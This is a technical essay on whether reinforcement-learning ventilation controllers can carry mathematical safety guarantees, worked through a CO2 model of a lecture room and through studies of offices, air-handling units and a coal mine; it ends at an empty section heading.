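# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning in ventilation and other physical control systems

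## Ventilation control, reinforcement learning and the kinds of guarantee

Mechanical ventilation uses fans, ducts and dampers to replace indoor air with outdoor air. People in a room add carbon dioxide (CO2), moisture and airborne particles, and the incoming air dilutes them. Engineers commonly use the CO2 concentration, in parts per million (ppm), to judge whether there is enough fresh air for the number of people in the room. Bringing in fresh air uses energy because the building has to heat, cool or dry it. Bian and Shi report in *Data-driven operator learning for energy-efficient building control* (2025) that when the University of California San Diego ran its buildings on maximum fresh air during office hours from spring 2020, their energy use rose to between 2 and 2.5 times the normal level.

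A ventilation controller decides, minute by minute, how much air to supply. Reinforcement learning can produce such a controller by having a program try out actions, usually in a simulator, and shift towards those that score well. The resulting controller may save energy on average, but training does not provide a safety guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the controlled system will stay within its limits, or settle where it should, provided that the stated assumptions hold. The first step towards such a proof is to specify what the controller does and exactly what the proof should establish.

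### The layers of a ventilation system

In most large buildings the air passes through an air-handling unit, a casing with fans, filters, dampers and heating and cooling coils. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), uses as its reference case a teaching building in British Columbia where one such unit serves six classrooms and an office area. Three dampers set how much air leaves the building, how much enters and how much recirculates. Sensors measure temperatures, airflow and supply-duct pressure, and often CO2 and humidity. The controller sends commands to the fans, the dampers and the valves on the coils. It must keep CO2 below a ceiling and temperature and duct pressure within set ranges, all within the physical limits of the fans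 and dampers. Control engineers call this equipment, together with the rooms it serves, the "plant", and any influence the controller cannot set, such as the weather or the number of people, a "disturbance".

The lowest layer of control consists of local loops, each of which holds one measured quantity at a target value, the setpoint. Most are PID loops, for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the loop's command is

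u = K [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d de/dt ]

where K, Tᵢ and T_d are constants that a technician tunes. The proportional term reacts to the present error, but on its own it leaves a permanent offset. The integral term removes the offset by adding up past error. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error changes, and HVAC engineers mostly leave it out, because buildings respond slowly and the term makes tuning harder.

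A supervisory layer above the loops chooses their setpoints and schedules, usually by fixed rules. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe one that opened a damper to 45% at up to 750 ppm of CO2, to 70% between 750 and 900 ppm, and fully above that. It applied a 100 ppm margin when CO2 was falling, to stop the damper from switching back and forth. CO2 still briefly exceeded the Danish Working Environment Authority's 1,000 ppm threshold, peaking at 1,046 ppm.

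A control loop steers towards its setpoint, but nothing in the loop prevents the measured value from going past it, so a setpoint is not a limit. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) compared controllers for a multi-zone system over five days. Under one controller with a ventilation setpoint of 950 ppm, the CO2 concentration reached 1,083 ppm, and compliance with the CO2 criterion was 97.29%.

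Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits explicitly. At every step, it uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of commands over a fixed horizon, subject to the limits. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation from new measurements. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a robust version that plans against limits tighter than the real ones. A second controller keeps the real state within a known distance of the plan for every disturbance up to a stated size, so the real state meets the original limits. This guarantee requires a model good enough to plan with and a bound on the model's error.

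### Reinforcement learning

A learned controller can do without that model once it is running. At each step it receives a state, meaning the sensor readings and whatever else describes the situation, and it returns an action, meaning a command to the equipment. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, here usually a neural network. After each action the training program computes a reward, a single number that scores what happened. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected value of the sum

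r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which the discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to run the fan of a simulated building of 1,200 cubic metres with 70 to 150 people in it. The state consists of the indoor temperature and its distance from 22 °C. The action is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the airflow as a fraction of 8 cubic metres a second. The reward falls with the square of the temperature error. CO2 appears in neither the state nor the reward, so on a cool day the policy alone could turn the fan down in a full room. A separate rule outside the network prevents this by computing how much fresh air the people present need and overriding any request for less.

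Developers train policies in simulation because trial and error in an occupied building would expose the occupants to the errors. But the simulator behaves differently from the real system, so a policy that did well in simulation may fail in the building. El Mabsout (2022) calls this the sim-to-real gap in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*.

The HVAC review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describes four ways to add a learned policy to the existing control layers. The policy can tune the constants of a PID loop, replace the loop and drive the equipment directly, share control with MPC, or choose setpoints for loops that stay as they are. The last option keeps more of the conventional protection than the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of this option on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The policy recommended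 setpoints to the existing controllers and returned control to the building's standard sequence when it had no safe action available.

### A lecture room in numbers

Bian and Shi built a detailed airflow simulation of a real lecture room in San Diego. The room measures 19 by 13 by 3.5 metres (864.5 cubic metres), and its ventilation can supply at most 10 air changes per hour (ACH), where one air change is a volume of fresh air equal to that of the room. Their fullest test case has 75 people, and they take 1,200 ppm as the highest acceptable CO2 concentration. We keep these figures but assume somewhat harsher conditions, with each person exhaling 18 litres of CO2 an hour instead of 14.4 and outdoor air containing 420 ppm instead of 400.

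Seventy-five people then add 1,350 litres, or 1.35 cubic metres, of CO2 an hour. Spread through 864.5 cubic metres, that raises the concentration by g ≈ 1,562 ppm per hour. Ventilation at a ACH swaps room air at concentration C for outdoor air at 420 ppm, and so lowers the concentration at the rate a(C − 420). Together:

dC/dt = g − a(C − 420)

With constant a, the concentration approaches the level at which the two terms cancel, C* = 420 + g/a. Setting C* to 1,200 ppm gives a = 1,562/780, or about 2.0 ACH. This is a fifth of what the fans can deliver and supplies about 23 cubic metres of fresh air per person per hour. With the fans off, the concentration rises by 26 ppm a minute and goes from the outdoor level to the limit in half an hour.

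The path between start and finish matters as much as the end point. From a starting value C₀ the solution is

C(t) = C* + (C₀ − C*) e^(−at)

with t in hours.

### Meeting the limit, invariance and stability

Control theorists distinguish two properties that one might want to prove: safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually do). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who drew it in 1977. El Mabsout gives the example of an oven, for which never exceeding 400 °F is one property and ending up at the desired 200 °F is another.

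A run in the lecture room satisfies the constraint if the concentration stays at or below 1,200 ppm from beginning to end. A set of states is invariant under a given controller if every run that starts in the set remains in it. If this holds for every disturbance within stated bounds, the set is a robust invariant set. A target is stable if the system stays near it and returns to it after a disturbance.

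A single fan setting shows how constraint satisfaction, invariance and stability differ. Suppose the ventilation is fixed at 1.5 ACH and 75 people enter a room full of fresh air for a 50-minute lecture. The concentration ends at 1,163 ppm, below the limit of 1,200 ppm, so this run satisfies the constraint. But the safe set, everything up to 1,200 ppm, is not invariant. If the previous class left the room at 1,100 ppm, which is also a safe state, the same lecture would cross the limit after 13 minutes. The room is also stable. If the 75 people stay, the concentration settles at 1,461 ppm from any starting point, and returns there after someone opens a window for a while. The range from 420 to 1,461 ppm is invariant, but that doesn't keep the room within the limit, since about a quarter of the range lies above it.

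Replacing the fixed setting with a switch that turns the fans to 10 ACH at 1,150 ppm and off at 800 ppm makes the safe set invariant for up to 75 people. But when the room is full, the concentration never settles and instead repeatedly rises for 13 minutes and falls for 6 until the lecture ends.

A stable target well inside the limits does not guarantee that the system stays within them either, because a controller's output can depend on past errors. The integral term of a PID loop keeps adding up error while the equipment is off overnight. In a simulated heating example by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, this accumulated error made a room overshoot its temperature target by more than 6 K after the morning restart. With the same tuning and a standard correction for the accumulation, the overshoot stayed below 0.5 K.

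*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that an asymptotically stable set, one that nearby runs stay close to and approach ever more closely, is invariant. At 1.5 ACH that set is the single point 1,461 ppm. Stability therefore makes the target invariant, but it doesn't establish anything about the safe set unless someone proves a connection between the two.

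Ames and colleagues restate a test for the invariance of the safe set that Mitio Nagumo found in the 1940s. The set is invariant if the system never moves outwards at its edge. At C = 1,200 ppm this means g − 780a ≤ 0, so the controller must supply at least 2.0 ACH whenever the concentration reaches the limit. Below the limit, any airflow is allowed. The test assumes that the controller reacts instantly. Equipment that reacts late has to start before the concentration reaches the limit, so it can only keep a smaller set invariant.

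### Three strengths of guarantee

Suppose the controller acts every five minutes through an eight-hour day, or 96 steps, and each step above 1,200 ppm counts as one violation. The available proofs for a learned policy differ in what they establish about the number of violations.

The weakest guarantee bounds the expected total cost, so that its average over many days stays at or below some budget d. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses this condition: it is a learning problem that maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a bound. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this formulation's popularity to convenience, since the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and the usual algorithms carry over. But the bound does not limit how violations are spread across days. With a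 budget of one five-minute step a day, a policy that exceeds the limit for five minutes every day satisfies the bound, as does one that stays within the limit on nineteen days out of twenty and exceeds it for 100 minutes on the twentieth.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) demonstrates the effect in a toy problem where each unit of reward brings one unit of damage. When expected damage is limited to c, the best policy keeps collecting reward with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. Its damage averages exactly c but varies widely between episodes. For c = 5, damage exceeds five units in about a third of episodes.

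A bound on the probability of violation is usually the stronger guarantee. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the whole day passes without a single step over the limit. For δ = 5%, the policy with one bad day in twenty meets this bound, but the policy with five bad minutes every day does not. The bound does not limit how severe the violations are on a bad day. A room that spends all eight hours over the limit one day in twenty also meets it, even though its expected total of 4.8 steps a day exceeds a budget of one. Neither kind of bound therefore implies the other in general.

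The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so limiting the expected number to a given value also limits the probability to that value, but not vice versa. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace the probability bound, which is hard to optimise directly, with a bound on the expected total that is stricter than necessary. For the lecture room, keeping the expected total to 0.05 steps, or 15 seconds, a day is enough to keep the probability of any violation that day within 5%. Discounting the total weakens this guarantee. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derive the size of the effect in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and with γ = 0.99 over 96 steps their formula turns a nominal 5% into 8.4%. They still trained their robots on the discounted total, because learning tended to stall when they used the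 probability constraint itself.

The strongest guarantee is that no violation occurs at any step, for any disturbance in a stated set. In the lecture room, the set might contain every pattern of arrivals and departures with at most 75 people, each exhaling at most 18 litres of CO2 an hour, and outdoor air at no more than 420 ppm. As long as the disturbances stay in the set, this guarantee implies both of the weaker ones, which concern averages and probabilities. However, it may be impossible to provide. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) deals with linear systems in which the allowed region contains no robust invariant set, whatever the controller does. The lecture room would be such a case if its fans could supply at most 1.5 ACH and the 75 people never left.

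Most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, meaning that violations reduce the reward but are not forbidden, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Such a penalty does not by itself bound how often or how far a limit is exceeded. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard guarantees for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, because they require accurate models and make the controller cautious. By that standard, a bound on the probability of violation seems adequate for CO2 in a lecture room, where opening the dampers can correct ten minutes at 1,250 ppm. It would be a poor substitute for a hard limit on the pressure a medical ventilator applies to a patient's lungs.

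### What every guarantee takes for granted

Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formulation of the problem. In the lecture room, the most fragile assumption may be how much CO2 each person produces. Bian and Shi's figures amount to 14.4 litres per person per hour, while the air-handling study by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues uses 36 litres (0.01 litres a second). With everything else unchanged, the first value requires 1.6 ACH and the second 4.0. If the higher figure is right, a proof that 2.0 ACH is enough is still mathematically valid, but the room settles near 1,980 ppm. Having more people in the room than the stated set allows has the same effect. With 90 people, 2.0 ACH leads to 1,357 ppm.

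Another assumption is that measurements are accurate. If the CO2 sensor reads 50 ppm low, a controller that holds the reading at 1,200 ppm holds the room at 1,250 ppm. Nanayakkara and colleagues show how to build in a margin that keeps the original safe set invariant under small measurement errors, and a somewhat larger set invariant under bigger ones. Probability bounds also depend on how often each disturbance occurs and on the conditions of the theorem behind them. Mestres and colleagues state that their robot experiments did not meet some of their theorem's conditions, including the number of simulated runs that the proof requires for each update.

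Finally, the balance equation treats the air as perfectly mixed, so C is an average over the room and can hide much higher local concentrations. Bian and Shi simulated the air in three dimensions. With 75 people and 5 ACH, the balance equation predicts 650 ppm from their inputs, close to their simulated mean of 616 ppm at a height of 1.6 metres, but the worst spot at that height averaged 1,203 ppm. In a 30-minute simulation with changing occupancy, a controller that planned using a predicted average violated the limit 37 times over 60 steps, compared with once for a controller that planned using the whole concentration field.

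## Why a trained ventilation policy has no guarantee

Ordinary training produces a network that scored well on the simulated days it was trained on. To prove that this network keeps CO2 below 1,200 ppm, an engineer would also need four things that ordinary training does not provide: a CO2 limit that the controller cannot exceed to save energy, a stated range of conditions, a bound on the network's errors, and a known relation between the sensor reading and the air that people breathe.

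In their HVAC review, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues attribute the lack of guarantees mainly to how training handles limits. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the system exceeds a limit, or end the simulated run early, and neither method gives a hard guarantee that the system will stay within its limits at every decision. The study cited in the review for this point concerns power grids, as do several figures in the review's comparison of controllers. The argument still applies to buildings because it depends on the form of the reward, not the equipment.

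### Limits written as penalties

The practice is at least twenty years old. In *Tunnel Ventilation Control Using Reinforcement Learning Methodology*, Chu, Kim and colleagues (2006) trained a controller with a single reward for keeping carbon monoxide and visibility in a road tunnel at adequate levels while using little fan power. They used an actor-critic method, in which one learned function chooses actions and another evaluates them. They report that the controller kept pollution within the allowable limit and improved on the energy use of a conventional scheme, in simulations with data from an existing tunnel and in an experiment. The reward that the HVAC review presents as representative today has the same structure, with an energy cost and a weighted penalty for leaving the comfort range added together.

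The lecture room shows what such a weight can and cannot do. Suppose that each air change per hour costs e for every hour of operation, and each ppm above 1,200 costs w per hour. In steady state the concentration is 420 + g/a, where g is 1,562 ppm per hour with 75 people and 3,123 with 150. The hourly cost of running at a ACH is then

J(a) = e a + w max(0, 420 + g/a − 1,200)

The limit holds from a = g/780 upwards, and beyond that point more air only adds cost. Below it, the slope of the cost is

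dJ/da = e − w g/a²

If this slope is still negative when a reaches g/780, the cheapest airflow is the one that just holds the limit. Putting a = g/780 into the slope gives the condition

w > e g/780²

or about e/390 with 75 people and e/195 with 150. The weight has to double because, in a fuller room, each ppm of reduction takes more air.

Suppose a developer tunes the policy on lectures with 75 people and settles on w = e/300. The policy keeps the room at 1,200 ppm, and the weight is large enough to do so for up to 97 people. With 150 people, the airflow with the lowest total cost is √(wg/e), or 3.2 ACH, but the limit requires 4.0, and the room settles near 1,390 ppm. The fans could meet the limit, since they can deliver 10 ACH. Keeping to the limit would cost 4.0e an hour, while violating it costs 3.85e, including the penalty. A policy that violates the limit all day therefore scores about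 4% better than one that keeps to it, and further training would not correct the violation.

Discounting makes the condition harder to meet, because the cost of running the fans is immediate and the CO2 builds up later. With a discount rate of ρ per hour, the condition for 75 people becomes w > e(2.0 + ρ)/780. A discount factor of 0.95 per five-minute step corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.62, which raises the threshold from e/390 to about e/300 and eliminates the apparent margin.

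The shape of the penalty matters as well. A penalty on the square of the excess has zero slope at the limit, so the first few ppm above 1,200 add almost nothing, and the airflow with the lowest total charge (for airflow plus penalty) always leaves the room slightly above the limit. A fixed charge applies in full as soon as the room exceeds the limit, but does not grow with the excess. For example, the charge might be 2e per hour above the limit, with a minimum airflow of 1 ACH. With 75 people, the total is 2.0e for complying and 3e for violating, so the limit holds. With 150 people, the total for complying rises to 4.0e, while the total for violating is still 3e. The lowest total then comes from running the fans at their minimum, and the concentration in the room rises toward 3,540 ppm.

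Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) use a fixed penalty of this kind in *Deep reinforcement learning control for co-optimizing energy consumption, thermal comfort*. They simulated a 56-square-metre office with six people, modelled on a test room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Every 15 minutes their policy sets the outdoor-air damper, the fan speed, the chilled-water temperature and an air purifier. During occupied hours, the reward subtracts the energy used in kilowatt-hours and weighted penalties for temperature and humidity outside the comfort range. It also subtracts 1 if fine particles (PM2.5) reach 10 micrograms per cubic metre and another 1 if CO2 reaches 1,000 ppm, so the CO2 penalty is the same at 1,001 ppm as at 1,500.

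In the simulated test from May to October, the policy kept CO2 below 1,000 ppm and used 21.4% less energy than a rule-based controller. Humidity exceeded 60% for 1.2% of the occupied time, compared with 10.8% for the rule-based controller. An MPC controller used even less energy than the policy (1,888 kWh compared with 2,239 kWh), but humidity exceeded 60% for 18.3% of the time and CO2 occasionally passed 1,000 ppm. Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to heat from people and equipment that the MPC model did not predict.

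The fixed penalty worked in this office for two reasons. The whole system used at most 0.22 kWh per occupied 15-minute step on average, so one step above the CO2 limit counted in the reward for more than four times as much as a typical step's energy use. The task was also easy, since six people in a room of that size need only about 0.75 ACH to stay below 1,000 ppm. A more crowded room would change both figures. Guo and colleagues describe the policy's performance as very sensitive to the reward's design, but they report a search over weights only for temperature and humidity.

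*Intelligent Mine Ventilation Systems* (2026) trains a policy, in simulation only, to set the angle of a louvre in a coal-mine roadway. The policy uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each of 90 louvre angles and picks the one with the highest estimate. Training applies a fixed penalty of 100 for dust above 1,000 milligrams per cubic metre, 200 for CO2 above 5%, and 500 for mine gas above 1% or oxygen outside the range of 19.5 to 23.5%. Gas at 1.1% therefore incurs the same penalty as gas at 5%, the level at which methane in air can explode.

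A penalty can support a proof only if someone shows that its weight exceeds the cost of compliance in every state and for every disturbance in the stated set. For the lecture room in steady state with at most 150 people, the weight must exceed e/195. This holds whether the developer picks the weight by hand or a Lagrangian method adjusts it during training. In a building with several zones, variable energy prices and a chiller, the cost of compliance has no simple formula, so taking the limit out of the reward is usually easier.

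### A limit enforced outside the policy

The air-handling study by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues does this for CO2. Its separate fresh-air rule overrides the policy whenever the policy requests less than

V = G N/(C_limit − C_out)

Here G is the CO2 that one person exhales, N is the number of people, and the denominator is the 1,000 ppm limit minus the outdoor level of 400 ppm. With 150 people, the formula gives 2.5 cubic metres a second, well below the fan's maximum of 8.

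At exactly 1,000 ppm, this amount of fresh air removes CO2 as fast as the people produce it, so the concentration cannot rise further. The simulated room therefore passes Nagumo's test whatever the network outputs. Of the learned ventilation controllers described here, this one comes closest to having a guarantee. According to the HVAC review, the design meets the ventilation requirement regardless of the learned policy.

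The guarantee depends on three conditions that the simulation satisfies automatically. The formula takes N from the simulated occupancy schedule, whereas a real building would have to count people. If the count is 10% too low, CO2 in the room settles at about 1,067 ppm. The formula also compares the total airflow with the fresh air that people need, so the dampers must bring in enough of the supply air from outdoors. When the override adds air that the policy did not request, the simulation raises the supply temperature so that the room receives the same amount of cooling. A real heating or cooling coil would have to do the same, or maintaining the CO2 guarantee would worsen temperature control.

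The energy saving came from conventional control logic. Over a simulated day, an on/off thermostat used 2,776 kWh for cooling, a PID controller 2,760 and the learned policy with a fixed share of fresh air 2,762. Consumption fell to 2,609 kWh, about 6% below the thermostat, only when the controller calculated the fresh air from occupancy and used outdoor air for cooling in suitable weather. The saving also removed the margin for errors in counting occupants, because this version ran right at 1,000 ppm, while the version with the fixed share had stayed below 910. The code printed in the paper appears to be a shortened version, and readers cannot use it to check these results because its simulated temperature moves towards the setpoint regardless of the action.

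### Optimising an average

Even a sufficient weight does not guarantee safety, because training maximises expected reward. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) notes that a policy with good average performance can still cause worst-case violations in occupied buildings, such as discomfort or equipment damage during extreme weather.

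The effect is strongest when the policy's inputs don't distinguish an unusual day from a normal one. Suppose a lecture slot usually has 75 people but has 150 one time in twenty, and the policy's only input is the clock. Let the weight w be e/100, almost twice what would be needed for a lecture known to have 150 people. Raising the airflow above 2.0 ACH helps in only one lecture in twenty, so the penalty counts for a twentieth of its value. The best policy therefore stays at 2.0 ACH every time, and the crowded lecture settles at 1,980 ppm in steady state. Averaged over all lectures, the excess is only 39 ppm. For the policy to ventilate for 150 people every time, w would have to be about e/10.

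A CO2 sensor largely removes this ambiguity because the reading rises faster in a crowded room. Guo and colleagues' office policy receives the indoor CO2 concentration as well as the time of day, but the air-handling policy gets no CO2 reading.

Averages over space can hide a violation in the same way. Bian and Shi's classroom controller uses a learned model of the air in the room to optimise six airflows and six vent angles at each step, and is not a reinforcement learning policy. Its objective sums the squared difference between predicted CO2 and 400 ppm over 7,462 points and six time steps, plus terms for energy and abrupt changes. The only hard limits in the optimisation are those of the vents. The 1,200 ppm limit is used only to score the results, so clean air elsewhere can outweigh a high concentration at a few points.

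A safety guarantee must hold for every disturbance in a stated set, or with a stated probability, whereas a good average only describes expected performance. The calculation must therefore account for a crowded lecture, however rare it is.

### Errors in the network

Even when the reward is specified perfectly, training produces a network that only approximates the best policy. In the penalty example, when the weight is large enough, the airflow with the highest reward for 75 people is exactly the 2.0 ACH needed to hold the limit, with no margin for error. A network that outputs 1.9 ACH lets the room settle at 1,242 ppm. If someone could prove that the error never exceeds 0.1 ACH, aiming for 2.1 ACH would solve the problem. But a small average error over the training data does not establish that bound, because the largest error may occur in a state that training rarely visited.

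Fixed penalties are particularly hard to learn accurately. The reward jumps at the limit, but the usual networks are continuous functions, so the learned estimate spreads the jump over a band on either side. The policy may therefore start to respond only above the limit.

The network in the mine study has a more basic problem. As *Intelligent Mine Ventilation Systems* describes it, the network passes its outputs through ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. It therefore cannot give an action a negative estimated value, even though an action that leads to a penalty of 500 should normally have one. Several dangerous louvre angles could all receive the value zero, and the policy would have no basis for choosing the least dangerous. The study reports reward curves that rise during training, but these do not rule out the problem.

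Learned models of the plant add further errors. Bian and Shi trained five networks to predict the CO2 field. Each had an error of about 6.3% on the training data and between 11.8 and 13.0% on new data. Averaging all five reduced the error on new data to 10.9%. They then set the energy cost to zero for one test case, so that running every vent at full airflow was clearly best. The averaged model led to this action, but some of the single models did not. In ordinary operation, nobody knows the best action in advance, so the same error would be hard to notice. The 10.9% figure also doesn't bound the error at any one seat, because it measures the whole field across many test samples.

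Some limits do not depend on the network's accuracy at all. For the commercial cooling trials, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes limits on actions, which a controller can guarantee by construction, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. Clipping a fan command to the permitted range works however wrong the network is. For a future reading the trials used a margin, and allowed an action only if

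μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the predicted reading, σ the estimated uncertainty of the prediction, α a chosen safety factor and u the limit. This amounts to a guarantee only if the true reading never exceeds μ + ασ. Estimating σ from the disagreement between several networks does not establish that, because networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Conditions absent from training

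These policies are trained on data that cover far fewer conditions than the plant will encounter. *Intelligent Mine Ventilation Systems* trained its policy in a simulator, a small neural network built from 3,630 measurements of one roadway in Inner Mongolia. The sensors recorded once a second, so the whole data set spans about an hour. The first 3,000 measurements were used to fit the simulator, and the remaining 630, which cover the next ten and a half minutes, to test it. The simulator explained 94% of the variation in the test period, but this is little evidence of how accurate it would be during a sudden release of gas, with a blocked roadway or in a different season. The paper then tested the trained policy on five combinations of initial gas and dust levels.

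Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues trained their air-handling policy for 300,000 one-second steps, or about three and a half days, on a single repeated daily pattern of weather and occupancy. They report results only for a 24-hour simulation with that same pattern, although they describe the policy as robust enough for all building load scenarios.

Guo and colleagues separated training from testing more carefully, using two weather stations in Seoul and air-pollution records from 2018 and 2022. However, the building model and weekday occupancy schedule stayed the same, apart from random variation of about 10% in the heat, moisture and CO2 that people and equipment produce. Their policy largely follows the time of day, opening the damper wider in the morning and afternoon and less at noon and in the evening. They state that it has to be retrained if the schedule for occupants, equipment or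 electricity prices changes. An evening event with twenty people would be such a change. The policy might still ventilate in response to the CO2 reading, but it was not trained or tested on that combination of inputs.

A network is reliable only within the range of its training data, and it does not indicate when an input falls outside that range. The HVAC review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues contrasts it with a numerical solver, which can report that it has found no solution. The network returns an output even for a state that cannot physically occur.

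More simulation helps, but only within the range of conditions it samples. If a policy completes 300 independent simulated days without a violation, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of days drawn in the same way would contain a violation. That claim does not cover a room with 150 people if the simulator never went above 80 people, the upper end of Bian and Shi's data.

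A proof must state the range of conditions it covers, such as at most 150 people and outdoor CO2 of no more than 420 ppm, and show that the guarantee holds for every combination within that range. The running system must also detect when conditions have left the range and switch to a controller that does not depend on the trained network.

### Sensors that miss what people breathe

Even if all of this succeeded and a network provably kept the reading at or below 1,200 ppm, the people in the room might still breathe air above the limit. In Bian and Shi's 30-minute simulation with changing occupancy, whether they do depends as much on where the air goes as on how much of it there is.

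| Controller | Steps above 1,200 ppm, of 60 | Energy, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum airflow | 0 | 100 |
| Constant 5 ACH | 17 | 50 |
| Airflow proportional to occupancy | 10 | 63.1 |
| Optimised on predicted average | 37 | 55.3 |
| Optimised on predicted CO2 field | 1 | 50.6 |

Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the controller that used the average left some part of the room above the limit for 18.5 minutes out of 30. It also used more energy than the controller that planned with the whole field. Bian and Shi explain that the controller using the average could not direct air towards the peaks because its predictions did not capture how they moved around the room.

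These simulation results favour the better controller in one respect, because it starts with six minutes of CO2 history at thousands of points, which no real classroom measures. After the first planning step, both the history and the forecast come from its own predictions. The evaluation uses CO2 levels on a plane 1.6 metres above the floor, roughly the breathing height of standing adults. Bian and Shi avoided the seated height because the simulated air is less reliable so close to the source of the exhaled CO2, so the results don't show what seated students would breathe.

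The other studies either assume this problem does not occur or leave it unresolved. The office and air-handling simulations treat the room air as perfectly mixed. In the mine, the sensors were 10 metres downstream of the louvre, where the flow is steady, and the policy learned to control concentrations there.

A proof could cover the worst breathing position if it included a bound on how far the level there can exceed the sensor reading. Across the three occupancy levels and five controllers in Bian and Shi's results, the worst spot was 2.4 to 3.9 times as far above the outdoor level as the mean was. If 3.9 were a valid bound for the lecture room, the limit on the mean would drop from 1,200 ppm to 620 ppm, which is 200 ppm above outdoor air. By the balance equation, 75 people would then need 7.8 ACH instead of 2.0, and 150 people would need 15.6, more than the fans can supply. The factor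 of 3.9 comes from a few simulated cases and is not a proven bound, but it suggests that better sensors or better air distribution could save more energy than a better policy.

### Conventional controllers also exceed limits

Controllers already in use also violate limits, and a building operator might object that nobody demands such proofs of them. In the classroom simulation, both constant airflow and the occupancy rule broke the limit more often than the controller that used the CO2 field. In the air-handling study, the thermostat let CO2 rise above 1,300 ppm. The rule-based controller in the office exceeded the particle limit 2.5% of the time, and the learned policy less than 0.1%. The HVAC review reports that on/off control alone makes room temperature swing by at least 1.1 °C, and that a PID loop can become unstable when the plant's response changes.

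If neither controller has a proof of safety, the learned one may well be safer, at least under the test conditions. But a lower violation rate in simulation does not guarantee safety. An engineer can, however, analyse a simple rule by hand. Bian and Shi's occupancy rule supplies one eighth of an air change per hour for each person. With their figures for exhaled CO2 and outdoor air, the balance equation gives a steady concentration of about 533 ppm for any number of people. These few lines of algebra show that the rule keeps a well-mixed room far below 1,200 ppm, and no calculation that short exists for a network with thousands of weights.

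The algebra holds only if its assumption about mixing does, though. With 15 people, the same rule delivered more than 100 cubic metres of fresh air per person per hour, yet the worst spot in the airflow simulation still reached 1,623 ppm. Stating the proof without its assumptions would have been as misleading as reporting a good average score for a network.

Comparing the two kinds of controller fairly also requires a common measure. The HVAC review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues lists one controller that changed comfort by less than 0.5 °C, another that stayed within 1.2 °C of its setpoint, and a third that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. These figures can't be converted into one another without further data. The review recommends that developers declare the permitted range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim. For CO2,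 the proof and the test should use the same concentration, measuring position and averaging time.

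## Stating the limit and checking that the equipment can hold it

Nobody can prove that a controller provides "good air" until someone turns the phrase into a requirement that engineers can check with instruments. The requirement needs a variable, a measuring position, a bound, an averaging period, a list of permitted exceptions and a range of disturbances. Before any training, an engineer can then check whether the fans could meet the requirement under the best possible controller, because if they couldn't, no learned policy will meet it either.

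### What a ventilation standard asks for

Standard 62.1 of ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, contains a fairly complete example. In an addendum, ASHRAE (2023) set out how CO2 readings may control the supply of fresh air. The controls must keep the concentration in a zone at or below

C_max = C_amb + ΔC

where C_amb is the outdoor level, which the designer may take to be 400 ppm, and ΔC depends on the type of room. It is 600 ppm for offices and ordinary classrooms and 1,200 ppm for lecture classrooms. The 1,200 ppm in the standard is therefore a rise above outdoor air, while the 1,200 ppm limit for the San Diego lecture room is a total. Confusing them would loosen the limit by about 400 ppm.

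The ΔC figure for lecture classrooms assumes 65 people per 100 square metres. The San Diego room has 75 people in 247 square metres, about 30 per 100, so the designer has to adjust ΔC. The standard requires 3.8 litres of fresh air a second per person plus 0.3 per square metre of floor, which is 4.26 litres a second per person at the assumed density and 4.79 in this room. ΔC falls by the same factor that airflow per person rises, to 1,100 ppm after rounding, which makes C_max 1,500 ppm. The design airflow is 359 litres a second, or 1.5 ACH. At that rate the full room settles at 1,461 ppm, slightly below the standard's limit but well above the stricter one.

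The addendum also specifies how to measure. Sensors go between 0.9 and 1.8 metres above the floor, with at least one per zone and one per 460 square metres, and must be accurate to within 75 ppm. The averaging period applies to the airflow, which may lag behind the number of people present as long as it is sufficient on average over at most an hour. If a sensor fails, the system must supply the full design airflow.

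As an exception, the system never has to supply more than the design airflow, whatever the CO2 concentration. A room at 2,000 ppm complies if the fans are delivering 359 litres a second, so C_max is a switching rule rather than a hard constraint. This makes compliance much easier to prove, because a controller commands airflow directly but influences concentration only through the room's response. An owner who wants a hard limit on concentration has to specify it separately.

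### Comfort, health and gas limits

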